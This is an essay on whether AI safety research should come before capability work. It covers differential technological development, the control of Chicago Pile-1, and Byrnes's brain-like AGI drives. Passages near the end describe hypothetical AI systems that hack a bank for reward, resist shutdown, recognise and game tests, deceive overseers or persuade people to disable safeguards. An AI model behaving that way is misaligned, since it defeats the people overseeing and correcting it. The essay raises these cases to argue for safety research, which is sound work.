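# Should safety research come before building powerful AI, and should research be chosen by its effects on safety?

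## What does it mean to put safety research first?

AI research teaches people how to make systems more powerful and how to get them to behave as people want. These two kinds of knowledge can grow at different rates. Some researchers argue that knowledge of control should come first, and that scientists and funders should choose projects accordingly. The idea is older than the current concern with AI, and much of its early literature is about nanotechnology and germs.

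A laboratory with money for one more project could spend the next year studying how an AI system comes to have its goals, or looking for ways to make the system learn faster from the same data. The first project is part of alignment, the work of making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. The second would add to the system's capability, meaning what it is able to do, regardless of its goals. A system can be very capable but poorly aligned, and it is then more dangerous than a less capable system with the wrong goals. The stakes would be higher still with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can.

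The choice between safety and capability is harder because a research project often advances both. Researchers who learn how goals form in an AI system may also learn how to train it better at everything, and other developers can then use the finding to build stronger products. This contribution from safety research to capability is called a capability spillover. A funder who cares about catastrophe therefore has to look beyond a project's label and consider its downstream safety effect, which is how much the project later raises or lowers the chance that people develop powerful AI without catastrophe.

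### Order, permission and choice of projects

"Safety first" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

Putting safety research first can mean that people should understand how to control a powerful system before they build the parts that make it powerful, much as Enrico Fermi's team worked out how to control a nuclear chain reaction before starting one. This report calls that the safety-first order. Following it doesn't by itself require forbidding any work, because a field could arrive at that order by speeding up work on control, by slowing down work that makes systems more powerful, or by luck.

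Those who want safety research to come first can also make the stronger claim that nobody should build the system until it meets a stated safety condition. People then have to write the condition, check whether it is met, and stop any developer who fails the check or never asks for one. In *Existential Risks* (2002), for example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory has just developed a general assembler, a machine that can build a wide range of objects atom by atom, at a time when destructive self-replicating machines are much easier to make than any defence against them. He would have states limit the use of assemblers until reliable countermeasures are in place, monitor the limits thoroughly, and, if persuasion failed, use force against countries that refused to join.

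Putting safety research first can also mean that researchers and funders should weigh downstream effects on safety when they decide what to study. A laboratory can do this with its own budget, without anyone else's cooperation. Because safety effects only have to be weighed, a project with a poor expected effect on safety might still go ahead for other reasons.

A funder can consistently accept this last claim and reject the one about permission. Suppose she thinks that no government or treaty could stop every developer from building AGI. She would then expect only careful developers to obey a permission rule. But she still has a budget to spend, and her pessimism about bans gives her a reason to spend it on alignment, since she expects someone to build AGI either way.

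The history of technology bans gives her pessimism some support. Anders Sandberg's book chapter *Differential Technology Development* reviews many attempts to ban or restrain technologies. Bans could work where the technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, where few people wanted it, or where one body both decided and enforced. A United Nations protocol of 1995 forbade blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, and interest in such weapons seems to have stayed low. The United States government's attempt to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s largely failed, because code is easy to copy and carry. Sandberg found no ban that was completely effective. Immense demand for AI would make a ban harder, but the largest systems need data centres that are hard to hide, which would make one easier.

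Sandberg also points out that a ban holds only if every capable party holds back, while a safeguard needs only one willing funder. The more parties there are, the more likely it is that one of them misjudges the danger and goes ahead. But a good safety project can still happen even if most funders wrongly turn it down.

Someone who thinks nobody can predict where a project will lead might instead let researchers follow their curiosity and require a strict check before anyone builds or releases the system. Others want safeguards to be developed faster but don't believe that this will be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a world with light regulation in which society relies on accelerating its defences. It is pessimistic about this approach because the defences would have to be good enough in every relevant domain, including blocking all weapons of mass destruction.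 On that view, the choice of projects can lower some risks, but restrictions have to deal with the rest.

An objection to one of these claims may not apply to the others. If bans are unenforceable, that is a serious problem for requiring permission to build AI, but it hardly affects a funder choosing between two grants. The funder would have more difficulty if research is unpredictable, because it would be hard to judge how each grant would affect safety. That unpredictability would mostly not affect a check on the finished system.

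### How the idea developed

Sandberg suggests that the earliest case may be the school of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era, whose members tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and spread knowledge of defensive warfare, hoping to make aggression impractical. The modern version comes from a 2002 paper by Bostrom, who starts by arguing that a ban probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Imperfect regulation may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could end humanity if the technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild.

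Bostrom thinks people can change how fast various technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. According to *Differential progress*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, Bostrom offered the proposal as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. It belongs mainly with the claims about order and choice of projects, although the assembler case shows that the same paper also allows for permission requirements backed by force in extreme cases.

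In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) thinks Bostrom gives up on bans too easily. A ban can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone, just as a front-door lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen gives the example of nuclear power. Public opposition never stopped it altogether, but plausibly made some kinds of reactor technology so expensive to develop that nobody did. He would keep bans as one tool within the strategy.

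Bostrom, later known for his warnings about AI, included superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) on his 2002 list of technologies to get early. He thought it should come before nanotechnology because it could help people build defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Nielsen suspects that few people today would class work on superintelligence as protective, which suggests that technologies can be hard to classify. He also quotes a 2019 restatement in which Bostrom refers to slowing the *development* of harmful technologies, instead of their *implementation* as he had in 2002. The change matters for research policy because a laboratory could still study a technology under a rule against implementing it, but might not be able to under a rule against developing it.

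Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the idea from technology to knowledge. They defined *differential intellectual progress* as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". Under this definition, a funder can favour a theorem about how an AI's goals behave, even though it isn't a technology. The Alignment Forum's *differential intellectual progress*, an entry on a site for alignment researchers, argues that the order matters for AGI in particular because building a safe AGI takes both the capability and a theory of how to make it safe, while building an unsafe one takes only the capability.

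Let C be the date when someone can build AGI, and A the date when someone knows how to align it. Unsafe AGI becomes possible at C, and safe AGI becomes possible at whichever date is later. If A comes after C, reaching C a year sooner adds a year of danger without bringing safe AGI closer, while reaching A a year sooner removes a year of danger. This assumes that A doesn't depend on C. If more capable systems help researchers learn alignment, faster capability work also brings A forward, and its overall effect depends on how far.

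Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, brought the idea into the academic literature on how governments and funders manage innovation. Sandberg, who is one of the co-authors, gives the principle in a single line in his chapter: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." The scheme has four categories, and Sandberg's chapter supplies the examples:

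- Risk-increasing technologies do gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe. Methods for making a dangerous germ spread more easily are a clear case.
- Safety technologies change the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does when it cuts the emissions of a fossil-fuel power plant.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm and leave the risky technology as it was. Sandberg's example is the seat belt. (A seat belt is bolted into the car, so the border with safety technologies is thinner than it looks.)
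- Substitute technologies give people the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuel.

Alignment is a safety technology in this scheme because it changes the AI. A vaccine against a germ that someone designed with an AI's help would be a defensive technology.

The approach Sandbrink and colleagues propose works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can also shift its timing. They find that both are "sometimes viable". In the revised abstract, they describe the approach as one lens among others and no substitute for wider governance. In the version published in *Science and Public Policy*, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), they use the title phrase as a new name for much the same proposal.

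### If people will build everything anyway

A natural reply is that it matters little whether safety research comes first. Sandberg's chapter discusses what Bostrom calls the technology completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If that is right, dangerous AI will arrive sooner or later, whatever research anyone funds.

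The conjecture is about which technologies people end up with, but the order in which they arrive also matters. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages. He argues that if they had come earlier, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World, and the world would still have ended up with both ships and vaccines. Technologies that arrive early also shape what follows, because they attract investment, set technical standards and influence the law. A safeguard that comes late may fit poorly into existing systems. In the 1960s the United States began to put coded locks on its nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. The military resented the locks, their introduction lagged for years, and according to one account Sandberg cites, officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

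Changing the order in which two technologies arrive is different from a plain delay. In a made-up example, a hazardous technology will arrive in year 10 and its safeguard in year 15 unless someone intervenes.

| Plan | Hazard arrives | Safeguard arrives | Unprotected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Move the safeguard to year 8 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Delay both by five years | 15 | 20 | 5 |
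| Delay only the hazard by five years | 15 | 15 | 0 |

If each unprotected year carries a 2% chance of disaster, five such years carry a chance of about 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). Delaying both technologies moves the dangerous period to years 15 to 20 but leaves the risk unchanged. Bringing the safeguard forward to year 8 reduces the risk to zero, on the generous assumption that the safeguard works perfectly, and people still get any benefits of the hazardous technology from year 10.

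For some technologies, the danger comes from switching them on, and many people fear that AGI is one of them. The safeguard then has to be ready by year 10, because one that arrives in year 11 is as useless for the first attempt as one that arrives in year 15. Shrinking the gap from five years to one, which would remove most of the risk in the 2% case, does not reduce the risk here.

Delaying both can sometimes be useful. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast a society should scale up a technology of uncertain harm, gives two reasons to go slowly: people learn whether the technology is harmful, and they gain time to write rules or invent remedies. The model can also allow for harms that are harder to fix once the technology is widely used. But if people spend the extra years working on remedies, they haven't really delayed the safeguard, and the case is closer to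 the last row of the table. So it matters a great deal whether a pause stops all research or only the research that makes the system powerful.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could hold back only the hazardous parts of technology. He argued that the parts of technology are so intertwined that only halting all progress would work. He wrote that attempts to separate secret military science from open science had succeeded for perhaps half a decade at a time. He meant this as discouragement, but a separation of half a decade would cover the whole gap in the example above.

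Longer delays also carry risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares step risk, which comes with a transition such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, with state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. Another year of delay is worthwhile if the alignment research done in that year lowers the risk from AI by more than other dangers add. If alignment research has diminishing returns, its yearly benefit will eventually fall below that added risk, since someone may build another dangerous technology during the delay, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. The paper favours some delay for AI but advises against delays of centuries.

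Developing the safeguard sooner avoids that drawback, but only works if someone can design it before the hazard exists. Sandberg's best example is encryption. A mature quantum computer would break nearly all the codes now in use, and government agencies and companies are already preparing replacements that should withstand it. They can do this because they know fairly precisely what such a machine would compute, whereas nobody has an equally precise description of AGI.

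## How did the builders of the first nuclear reactor work out its control in advance?

The builders of the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, had a precise description of it before they switched it on. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago started a chain reaction in a huge stack of graphite bricks and uranium, watched it grow, and shut it down. People who argue that control should come before power often cite this reactor because its builders knew how to stop the reaction before they started it. But the builders learned much of this by building and measuring smaller piles, which affects what the example can show about AI.

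### Why a person could control the pile by hand

When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split, releasing energy and a few new neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, some escape from the pile, and other materials absorb the rest. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. If k is 0.9, a thousand neutrons become 900, then 810, and the reaction dies away. If k is exactly 1, the reaction holds steady and the pile is critical, and if k is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially.

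The builders could raise k by making the pile larger, since a smaller share of the neutrons then escapes through the surface, or by using purer graphite and uranium. They could lower k with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons very readily. Their control rods were strips of cadmium (and in one case boron steel) that slid into slots in the pile. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), the team's technical report, states that any one cadmium strip was enough to stop the reaction. With all the rods out, k was about 1.0006.

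A gain of 0.06% per generation is small, but generations in a pile are short. Most new neutrons are prompt, meaning they leave the nucleus almost the instant it splits. In graphite, a prompt neutron lasts about a thousandth of a second before it is absorbed or escapes. About 0.65% of neutrons are delayed. They come from the radioactive fragments of the nucleus, on average about 13 seconds after it splits.

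Let ℓ be the average time from one generation to the next. In t seconds, the intensity of the reaction changes by a factor of roughly e^((k − 1)t/ℓ). If every neutron were prompt, ℓ would be 0.001 seconds. The delayed neutrons, fewer than one in a hundred, raise it to about 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13, or 0.086 seconds, which is more than eighty times longer.

| At k = 1.0006 | Average generation | Time to double | Growth in one minute |
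|---|---|---|---|
| If all neutrons were prompt | 0.001 s | 1.2 s | about 4 × 10¹⁵-fold |
| With 0.65% delayed | 0.086 s | about 100 s | about 1.5-fold |

Something would have melted before the power reached that astronomical figure. In the ten seconds a person might need to notice a problem and react, the power would have grown about 400-fold in a pile with no delayed neutrons, compared with a few percent in the real pile.

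With all the cadmium out, Fermi measured a doubling about every minute, somewhat faster than the table gives. The simple average underestimates the growth rate because the delayed neutrons' share is always below 0.65% in a growing reaction. A calculation that follows the delayed neutrons separately gives a doubling time of just under 80 seconds, close to his rough figure.

Delayed neutrons slow the reaction this much only while it can't grow without them. At k = 1.0006, each generation of prompt neutrons produces 1.0006 × 0.9935 ≈ 0.994 times as many prompt neutrons, so the prompt chain dies out and growth depends on the delayed neutrons. Once k passes about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain growth alone, and the pile is prompt critical. At k = 1.01, the intensity would grow about thirtyfold every second. Chicago Pile-1 went less than a tenth of the way from k = 1 to k = 1.0065.

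The reactor turned out to be easy to run. The operator pulled the last strip all the way out, waited a few minutes for the reaction to reach the desired level, and pushed the strip back to about the critical position. After that he moved it a centimetre or two now and then, mostly to make up for changes in atmospheric pressure. The intensity took hours to change much when the strip was one centimetre from the critical position. The team had also built a circuit to hold the intensity constant automatically, but hardly used it.

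### How the team learned this

Physicists found the delayed neutrons within months of discovering fission, before anyone had built a reactor. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in late 1938. Richard Roberts, R. C. Meyer and P. Wang reported delayed neutrons early in 1939, and Szilard and Zinn (1939) cited that work in a letter dated 16 March on their own measurements of the neutrons that fission gives off.

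*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official history of the bomb project, describes how much the delay of some neutrons eased control of the reactor. It quotes measurements that Snell, Nedzel and Ibser reported from Chicago on 15 May 1942, less than seven months before the pile ran. To find out how many neutrons come late, and how late, they made neutrons with the university's cyclotron and measured how strong the delayed emission was compared with the instantaneous emission and how it faded with time.

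Nobody yet knew whether k could exceed 1, because impurities in graphite and uranium absorb neutrons and too few might survive. According to *The First Pile* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1946), a narrative based largely on interviews with the scientists, thirty experimental piles preceded the final one. All were subcritical, meaning too small to sustain a reaction. The team was still using such piles to learn about control after Walter Zinn had ordered the dies for pressing the uranium in July 1942, so work on control overlapped with work on the reactor.

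The physicists could learn a lot about a critical pile from a subcritical one. They put a neutron source near the bottom of a small pile and placed thin indium foils at different heights. The neutrons made the foils radioactive, and the team measured this radioactivity with a counter to work out how many neutrons had reached each height. The neutron intensity fell exponentially with height, and it fell more slowly if the uranium was producing more new neutrons. From the rate of fall, the team could calculate the k of an infinitely large pile with the same materials and spacing.

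In pile 18, made with uranium oxide and ordinary graphite, the intensity dropped by a factor of e every 62.7 centimetres, which implied a k of 1.032. Pile 27 had purer graphite, and its figures were 64.5 centimetres and 1.039. Uranium metal, which the team tested in pile 29, did best, at 71.1 centimetres and about 1.07. These piles were too small to run away, because they lost too many neutrons through their sides, but Fermi could tell from the results that a large enough pile would work.

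The final pile was itself an experiment while it was going up. Every night the team left an indium foil near its centre and measured the foil's activity, A, the next morning. They compared A with the square of the pile's effective radius, R. If the materials had a k of exactly 1 at infinite size, R²/A would have stayed constant as the pile grew. With better materials the ratio falls, and it reaches zero at the critical size. These are some of Fermi's readings:

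| Layers built | A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | grows without limit | – |

A straight line through the readings at 36 and 45 layers reaches zero at about layer 53. A line through the last two readings reaches zero at layer 56, which is about where the pile became critical. The early forecast put the critical layer too low, which was the safer error, and the forecasts improved as the pile neared that layer. Well before then, the builders put cadmium strips into the pile and took them out only once a day to check how close it was to becoming critical.

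The original design had been much further off. It called for a sphere of about 75 layers, but the pile went critical at around three quarters of that height. Based on the small piles, the team had underestimated k by about 0.003 or 0.004. In the reactor this would be a large error, since the whole margin between criticality and prompt criticality is 0.0065.

A rough estimate from Fermi's figures is that the full 26-foot sphere his team had planned would have had a k of around 1.01 with every strip out, which is past prompt criticality. This assumes that the outer layers were as good as the rest, and they would have been worse. The team would still have had its rods, so it need not have ended badly. But if the team had relied on theory alone, it would have built a more dangerous machine than it expected. It stopped one layer past the critical size because of its measurements.

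### The safeguards, and the day itself

There were several ways to shut down the pile. If the neutron intensity passed a set level, weights would pull the safety rods in, which took about two seconds. Another weighted rod hung from a rope that Norman Hilberry stood ready to cut with an axe. Three men waited above the pile to flood it with a cadmium solution if the rods failed. The group rehearsed all this beforehand.

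The physicists who built the controls wrote in an appendix to Fermi's report that they had prepared an elaborate system because of an "initial lack of knowledge" about the pile's behaviour. After running the pile, they found they could simplify the controls. The team had prepared for the possibility that its theory was wrong, although the theory turned out to be very good.

On the day of the test, George Weil drew out the last control rod in steps. After each step Fermi predicted where the neutron intensity would level off, and by Allardice and Trapnell's account he was right every time. Just before lunch the automatic rods dropped into the reactor because someone had set the trip level too low. In the afternoon Fermi asked Weil to pull the rod out another foot and said that this time the intensity would keep climbing, and it did.

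In some other respects the experiment was reckless. The pile had no radiation shield or cooling system, and it stood under the stands of a stadium in a large city. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, Fermi persuaded the laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, that his calculations ruled out a runaway reaction, but the page also quotes the official historians, who called the decision a "gamble". The physicists followed the safety-first order fairly well, but the Army was already negotiating with the DuPont company to build a $350 million plutonium plant on the same principles before anyone had seen the pile work.

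### How long did it run?

According to many accounts, the pile ran for 28 minutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the danger of superintelligent AI, give more detail in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that the pile's radioactivity doubled every two minutes and rose about 16,000-fold, which is fourteen doublings (2¹⁴ = 16,384). Both numbers are open to some doubt.

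The 28-minute figure goes back at least to Allardice and Trapnell, who wrote that the reaction started at 3:25 p.m. and ended at 3:53. A footnote in the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) moves the start to 3:36, citing Herbert Anderson, who was there, and calls this the accepted official time. The booklet still gives the duration as 28 minutes and the shutdown time as 3:53, although 3:36 to 3:53 is only 17 minutes. According to the Nuclear Museum, the shutdown came less than five minutes after Fermi announced success. That could fit a 17-minute run if Fermi spent most of it confirming the reaction with his slide rule before the announcement.

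Fermi's report doesn't give the length of the run, but its figures can be used to check how much the power rose. He converts foil readings to power at 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ watts for each count per minute. When the pile was 54 layers high and still subcritical, its reading of 12,400 corresponded to about 3 thousandths of a watt. Smyth puts the power at the end of the first run at about half a watt, roughly 175 times more. Just before Weil's last pull, the finished pile was within a foot of rod withdrawal of becoming critical. It was probably already running at a higher power than at 54 layers, which would make the rise after that pull less than 175-fold.

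For a 16,000-fold rise, the pile would have had to start the run as weak as it had been at about 24 layers, when it was less than half built. A rise that large might be roughly right for the whole day, starting with all the cadmium in. During the self-sustaining run alone, the pile more likely rose a couple of hundredfold at most. Doubling every two minutes gives a rise of about 360-fold in 17 minutes and 16,000-fold in 28, so 17 minutes fits much better.

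The accounts also differ on what stopped the reactor. In Allardice and Trapnell's story, Fermi calls for the emergency rod and Zinn drops it in. In his report, Fermi wrote that the automatic safety device tripped. The report was written much closer to the event, so it is probably more reliable. The numbers should be right in a story about the value of exact prediction, but these differences don't change the physics, since the growth was slow and Fermi had predicted it.

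### What the theory missed

Fermi's pile ran at half a watt in its first test and at 200 watts in a second test ten days later. The team went no higher because of the radiation in and around the building. The first production reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, was designed for 250 million watts. When operators brought it up to power in September 1944, the reaction began to weaken after a few hours and then stopped. Some hours later it restarted, then weakened again.

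The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms as the products of fission decay. It absorbs neutrons even more strongly than cadmium. It builds up in quantity only at high power, so the problem could not have appeared in the Chicago pile. DuPont's engineers had insisted on room for about a third more fuel than the physicists had asked for. Filling the extra channels raised k enough to overcome the xenon.

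The surprise at Hanford shut the reactor down, whereas the surprise in the Castle Bravo bomb test of March 1954 made the explosion much larger than forecast. The bomb's designers knew that the lithium-6 in the fuel would feed the explosion, and assumed that the lithium-7 would do almost nothing. But the fast neutrons in the explosion turned lithium-7 into more fuel. Yudkowsky and Soares put the yield at three times the forecast, but the usual figures are 15 megatons against about 6, which is closer to two and a half times. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

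Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Fermi could have been surprised. They think part of Chicago might be uninhabitable today if some unknown effect had raised k from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the reaction grew, faster than anyone could throw in cadmium. Even when people know the rules at the power levels they have tested, new ones may still appear at higher power.

There is some disagreement about what kind of failure caused the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Steven Byrnes discusses it in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (revised 2024), the opening of his series on the safety of AGI built on the same principles as the human brain. He says the accident happened because people failed to follow best practices, not because nobody knew how to control a chain reaction. The first international review similarly put most of the blame on the operators.

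INSAG-7, a 1992 report by the same advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, revised the group's findings. It still criticised the operators and the plant's safety culture but gave far more weight to the design. In this type of reactor, the reaction could speed up when cooling water boiled away. The control rods were also flawed, because each had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. If a rod was fully withdrawn, pushing it back in first replaced water with graphite at the bottom of the core, which increased the reaction there for a few seconds. Nearly all the rods were out when the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button.

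Specialists had noticed the rod effect in 1983, but nobody made sure that the operators understood it. Byrnes is right that the knowledge existed, though the failure began with the designers. He also says that technical researchers should make good practice cheap and hard to get wrong. INSAG-7 supports this advice better than it supports his account of the accident, because even operators who followed every rule would have had a shutdown system that could briefly make things worse.

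### What can this tell us about AI?

Byrnes thinks people should have a technical solution to AGI accidents before they start programming AGI, just as Fermi had control rods before he started building the pile. He thinks it would be even better to have the solution ten or twenty years ahead. He doesn't expect it to be complete, since control rods reduced the risk from reactors without eliminating it, and later designs reduced it further.

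This history supports doing safety research before building more than it supports starting that research twenty years ahead. Physicists discovered delayed neutrons less than four years before the pile ran, and the careful measurements in Chicago came in the last year before it ran. The team was still designing and improving the rods while the pile was being built. They had the idea of a neutron absorber early, but a working safety rod also needed a weight, a catch, a reliable detector and a known trip level. There may still be good reasons to want twenty years for AGI.

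The pile had few of the inspections, committees and rulebooks that a modern regulator would demand. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it stayed safe because Fermi understood it, and that inspectors without that understanding would have been no help. They put more weight on this kind of knowledge than on whether safety research comes before building. In their view, nobody understands AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions.

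They are right that paperwork can't replace knowledge, but they give too little credit to the team's backups. They also say Fermi chose not to pull the rod out further once k had reached 1.0006, but that was the value with all the cadmium already removed. The builders had stopped adding layers just past the critical size, so the operator could not have made the reactor prompt critical. Limiting the reactor's size in this way was probably the experiment's best safety idea, and it depended on knowing fairly exactly where the dangerous threshold lay.

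Nobody knows of such a threshold for AI. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they train it with more computing power, but they can't predict from this which abilities the model will gain or what it will try to do. They have no quantity like R²/A that they could plot from model to model and follow down to zero. If they stop at an intermediate size, they can't tell whether they are far from any threshold, as the pile was at layer 30, or close to one, as it was at layer 56.

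The builders of the pile could also trust their extrapolations, because the same physics governed small and large piles. Researchers can learn some things about large AI models from small ones, but the danger people worry about most is a system able to deceive or overpower its overseers, and a model too weak to do either may never show what a stronger one would do. Xenon at Hanford was a mild version of this problem, since its effect stayed hidden until the reactor ran at high power.

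Unlike the neutrons in a reactor, an AI system might also react to the people trying to control it and influence them. It might recognise a test and pass it for the wrong reasons, or persuade someone to leave a safeguard off. Even with a good theory of how such a system learns, its builders might not know whether a particular safeguard would work, because the system could be looking for ways around it.

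Fermi's control of the pile also depended on delayed neutrons, which are a natural feature of fission. If all neutrons were prompt, controlling a pile by hand would have been hopeless, however well anyone understood it. Developers of AGI might find a similar lucky fact that gives them time to react, but they can't count on one.

These differences may not all favour understanding first, but they make a convincing case that people need to know a lot before they switch on a powerful AI. If controlling a slow chain reaction with no aims of its own took this much knowledge, controlling a system that might resist correction surely takes more. If people can't measure how close the danger is, that is no reason to keep adding layers.

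Waiting would not necessarily give people this knowledge. Fermi's team could use their time well because they could build thirty small piles, and their measurements carried over to the large one. Without experiments of that kind, ten more years of thinking might produce elegant theories about the wrong sort of system. Someone who believes that no such experiments exist for AGI might decide never to build it, or might give up on prediction and put all their effort into backups. The reactor example doesn't show which choice is wiser, although Hanford's spare fuel channels support having generous backups in either case.

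The pile also raises a difficulty for putting safety research first. Its powerful part was the lattice of uranium and graphite, and the team had to build pieces of that lattice to learn how to control the whole. But they refused to go past the threshold before they could predict what would happen beyond it. The Chicago experiment supports that more modest rule well. The stronger rule, that safety research should come before building the powerful part, needs a system whose control can be studied separately from its power. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would be such a system, because researchers could work on its innate drives before they understood how it learns.

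## Which parts of a brain-like AI should be understood first?

A brain-like AGI would need a way to learn about the world and a set of drives that make it prefer some outcomes to others. Byrnes thinks people should understand the drives first, ideally long before they understand the learning. But he thinks nearly all the neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study how the brain learns from rewards, and few of them ask how it calculates those rewards.

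### The learner and its teacher

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes writes that the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. It includes the cortex, the folded outer layer that handles most complex thought, as well as the hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He says these parts learn from scratch, which means they produce random, useless output early in life and become useful as experience adjusts billions or trillions of internal settings.

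The steering subsystem is basically the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It is mostly innate, because genes specify its circuits. For instance, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark blob overhead, which is often a bird, and connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run. A mouse that had to learn this by trial and error would probably be killed before it succeeded.

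The steering subsystem also trains the learning subsystem, mainly by sending it reward signals. Squirrels and people have vaguely similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem might send a reward for burying nuts, while a person's might send one for gaining status. Programmers do something similar in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. The same program can get very good at chess or Go, depending on which game the reward comes from.

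Byrnes's account of two subsystems differs from the old theory that humans have a reasoning "new brain" stacked on top of a "lizard brain". He calls that theory rubbish because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all its layers. He thinks both subsystems have grown more elaborate since then, but that flexible intelligence needs a very large learning subsystem. The telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the learning subsystem, takes up 22% of brain volume in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans.

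### Why the drives should come first

Byrnes sorts the drives that a developer could give an AGI into three groups.

| Kind of drive | Examples | Needed for intelligence? | Would developers add it by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aids to learning | Curiosity, attention to human speech | Probably | Yes |
| Other human drives | Sympathy, guilt, sense of fairness, fear of spiders | No | No |
| Invented drives | Raising a bank balance, designing a better solar cell | No | Yes, if they are obvious and easy to write |

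A team in a hurry would reverse-engineer the learning subsystem, add some curiosity, and invent a drive for whatever job it wanted done. It could leave out sympathy, because the system would be intelligent without it. A drive to raise a bank balance, for example, would work well for a while. Once the system was capable enough, it might find that hacking the bank raised the balance faster, and that people could stop it by switching it off. The developers would then want to add kindness or obedience but wouldn't know how. The human circuits for kindness may be so complicated that nobody could work them out before someone built an AGI that couldn't be controlled.

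If researchers understood the social drives first, developers could at least choose to build them in. But Byrnes's order helps only if research on the drives doesn't bring AGI much closer.

Byrnes argues that the drives need their own research because planning ability doesn't produce them. His example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and Atari games by planning ahead. It scores a plan by adding up predicted rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a programmer set every reward to zero, every plan would score zero and the program would have no basis for choosing among them. Byrnes says it would produce random outputs forever. It might instead settle into an arbitrary habit, since MuZero also learns to imitate the results of its own searches, but it wouldn't develop a drive to protect the ghosts in Pac-Man.

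The example shows that intelligence doesn't automatically bring kindness. It is less useful against the more plausible idea that a curious AI might become kind if it grew up among people. Against that idea, Byrnes cites high-functioning sociopaths, who grow up among people and can answer quiz questions about ethics correctly and carry out elaborate plans, but aren't motivated by ethics. They are good evidence that intelligence doesn't require the usual sympathy. But they still have most other human drives, including some social ones, so they can't show how well a mind would learn without any of these drives.

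### What the builders of brain-like AI might reply

In 2024 Byrnes put this argument to Dileep George, who co-founded the AI companies Numenta and Vicarious and was then at DeepMind. Both expect AGI to come from something like the cortex's learning algorithm, which they think is much the same across the cortex. George wants to find that algorithm. In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) call building AGI "an exercise in finding the right set of inductive biases", meaning the built-in assumptions that let a learner generalise from a few examples. Byrnes would like George to solve alignment first and then go back to the cortex.

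George gave Daniel Faggella an interview titled *Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor*, so he has views about what AGI should be for. But Byrnes couldn't recall George ever discussing an AGI's motivation, so he responded to a range of things George might say.

The builders of AGI can't leave motivation out, because people want AGI to invent new science and to design and run factories. That work takes trial and error and planning towards a result, and a system that does it has to prefer some results to others. Its builders will therefore give it motives whether or not anyone has studied them. Jeff Hawkins, George's co-founder at Numenta, writes in *A Thousand Brains* that the cortex learns a model of the world "which by itself has no goals or values". Byrnes agrees, but nobody plans to build a cortex by itself.

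Hawkins also seems to think that good motives belong to the cortex. He describes people using intelligence to imagine a better future while the old brain "could ruin everything". Byrnes seems right to say that this contradicts the earlier passage, because a cortex without goals or values couldn't prefer a better future to a worse one. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that are central to aggression, and others central to caring for young and longing for company. If people are similar, their generosity comes from the old brain as much as their greed does.

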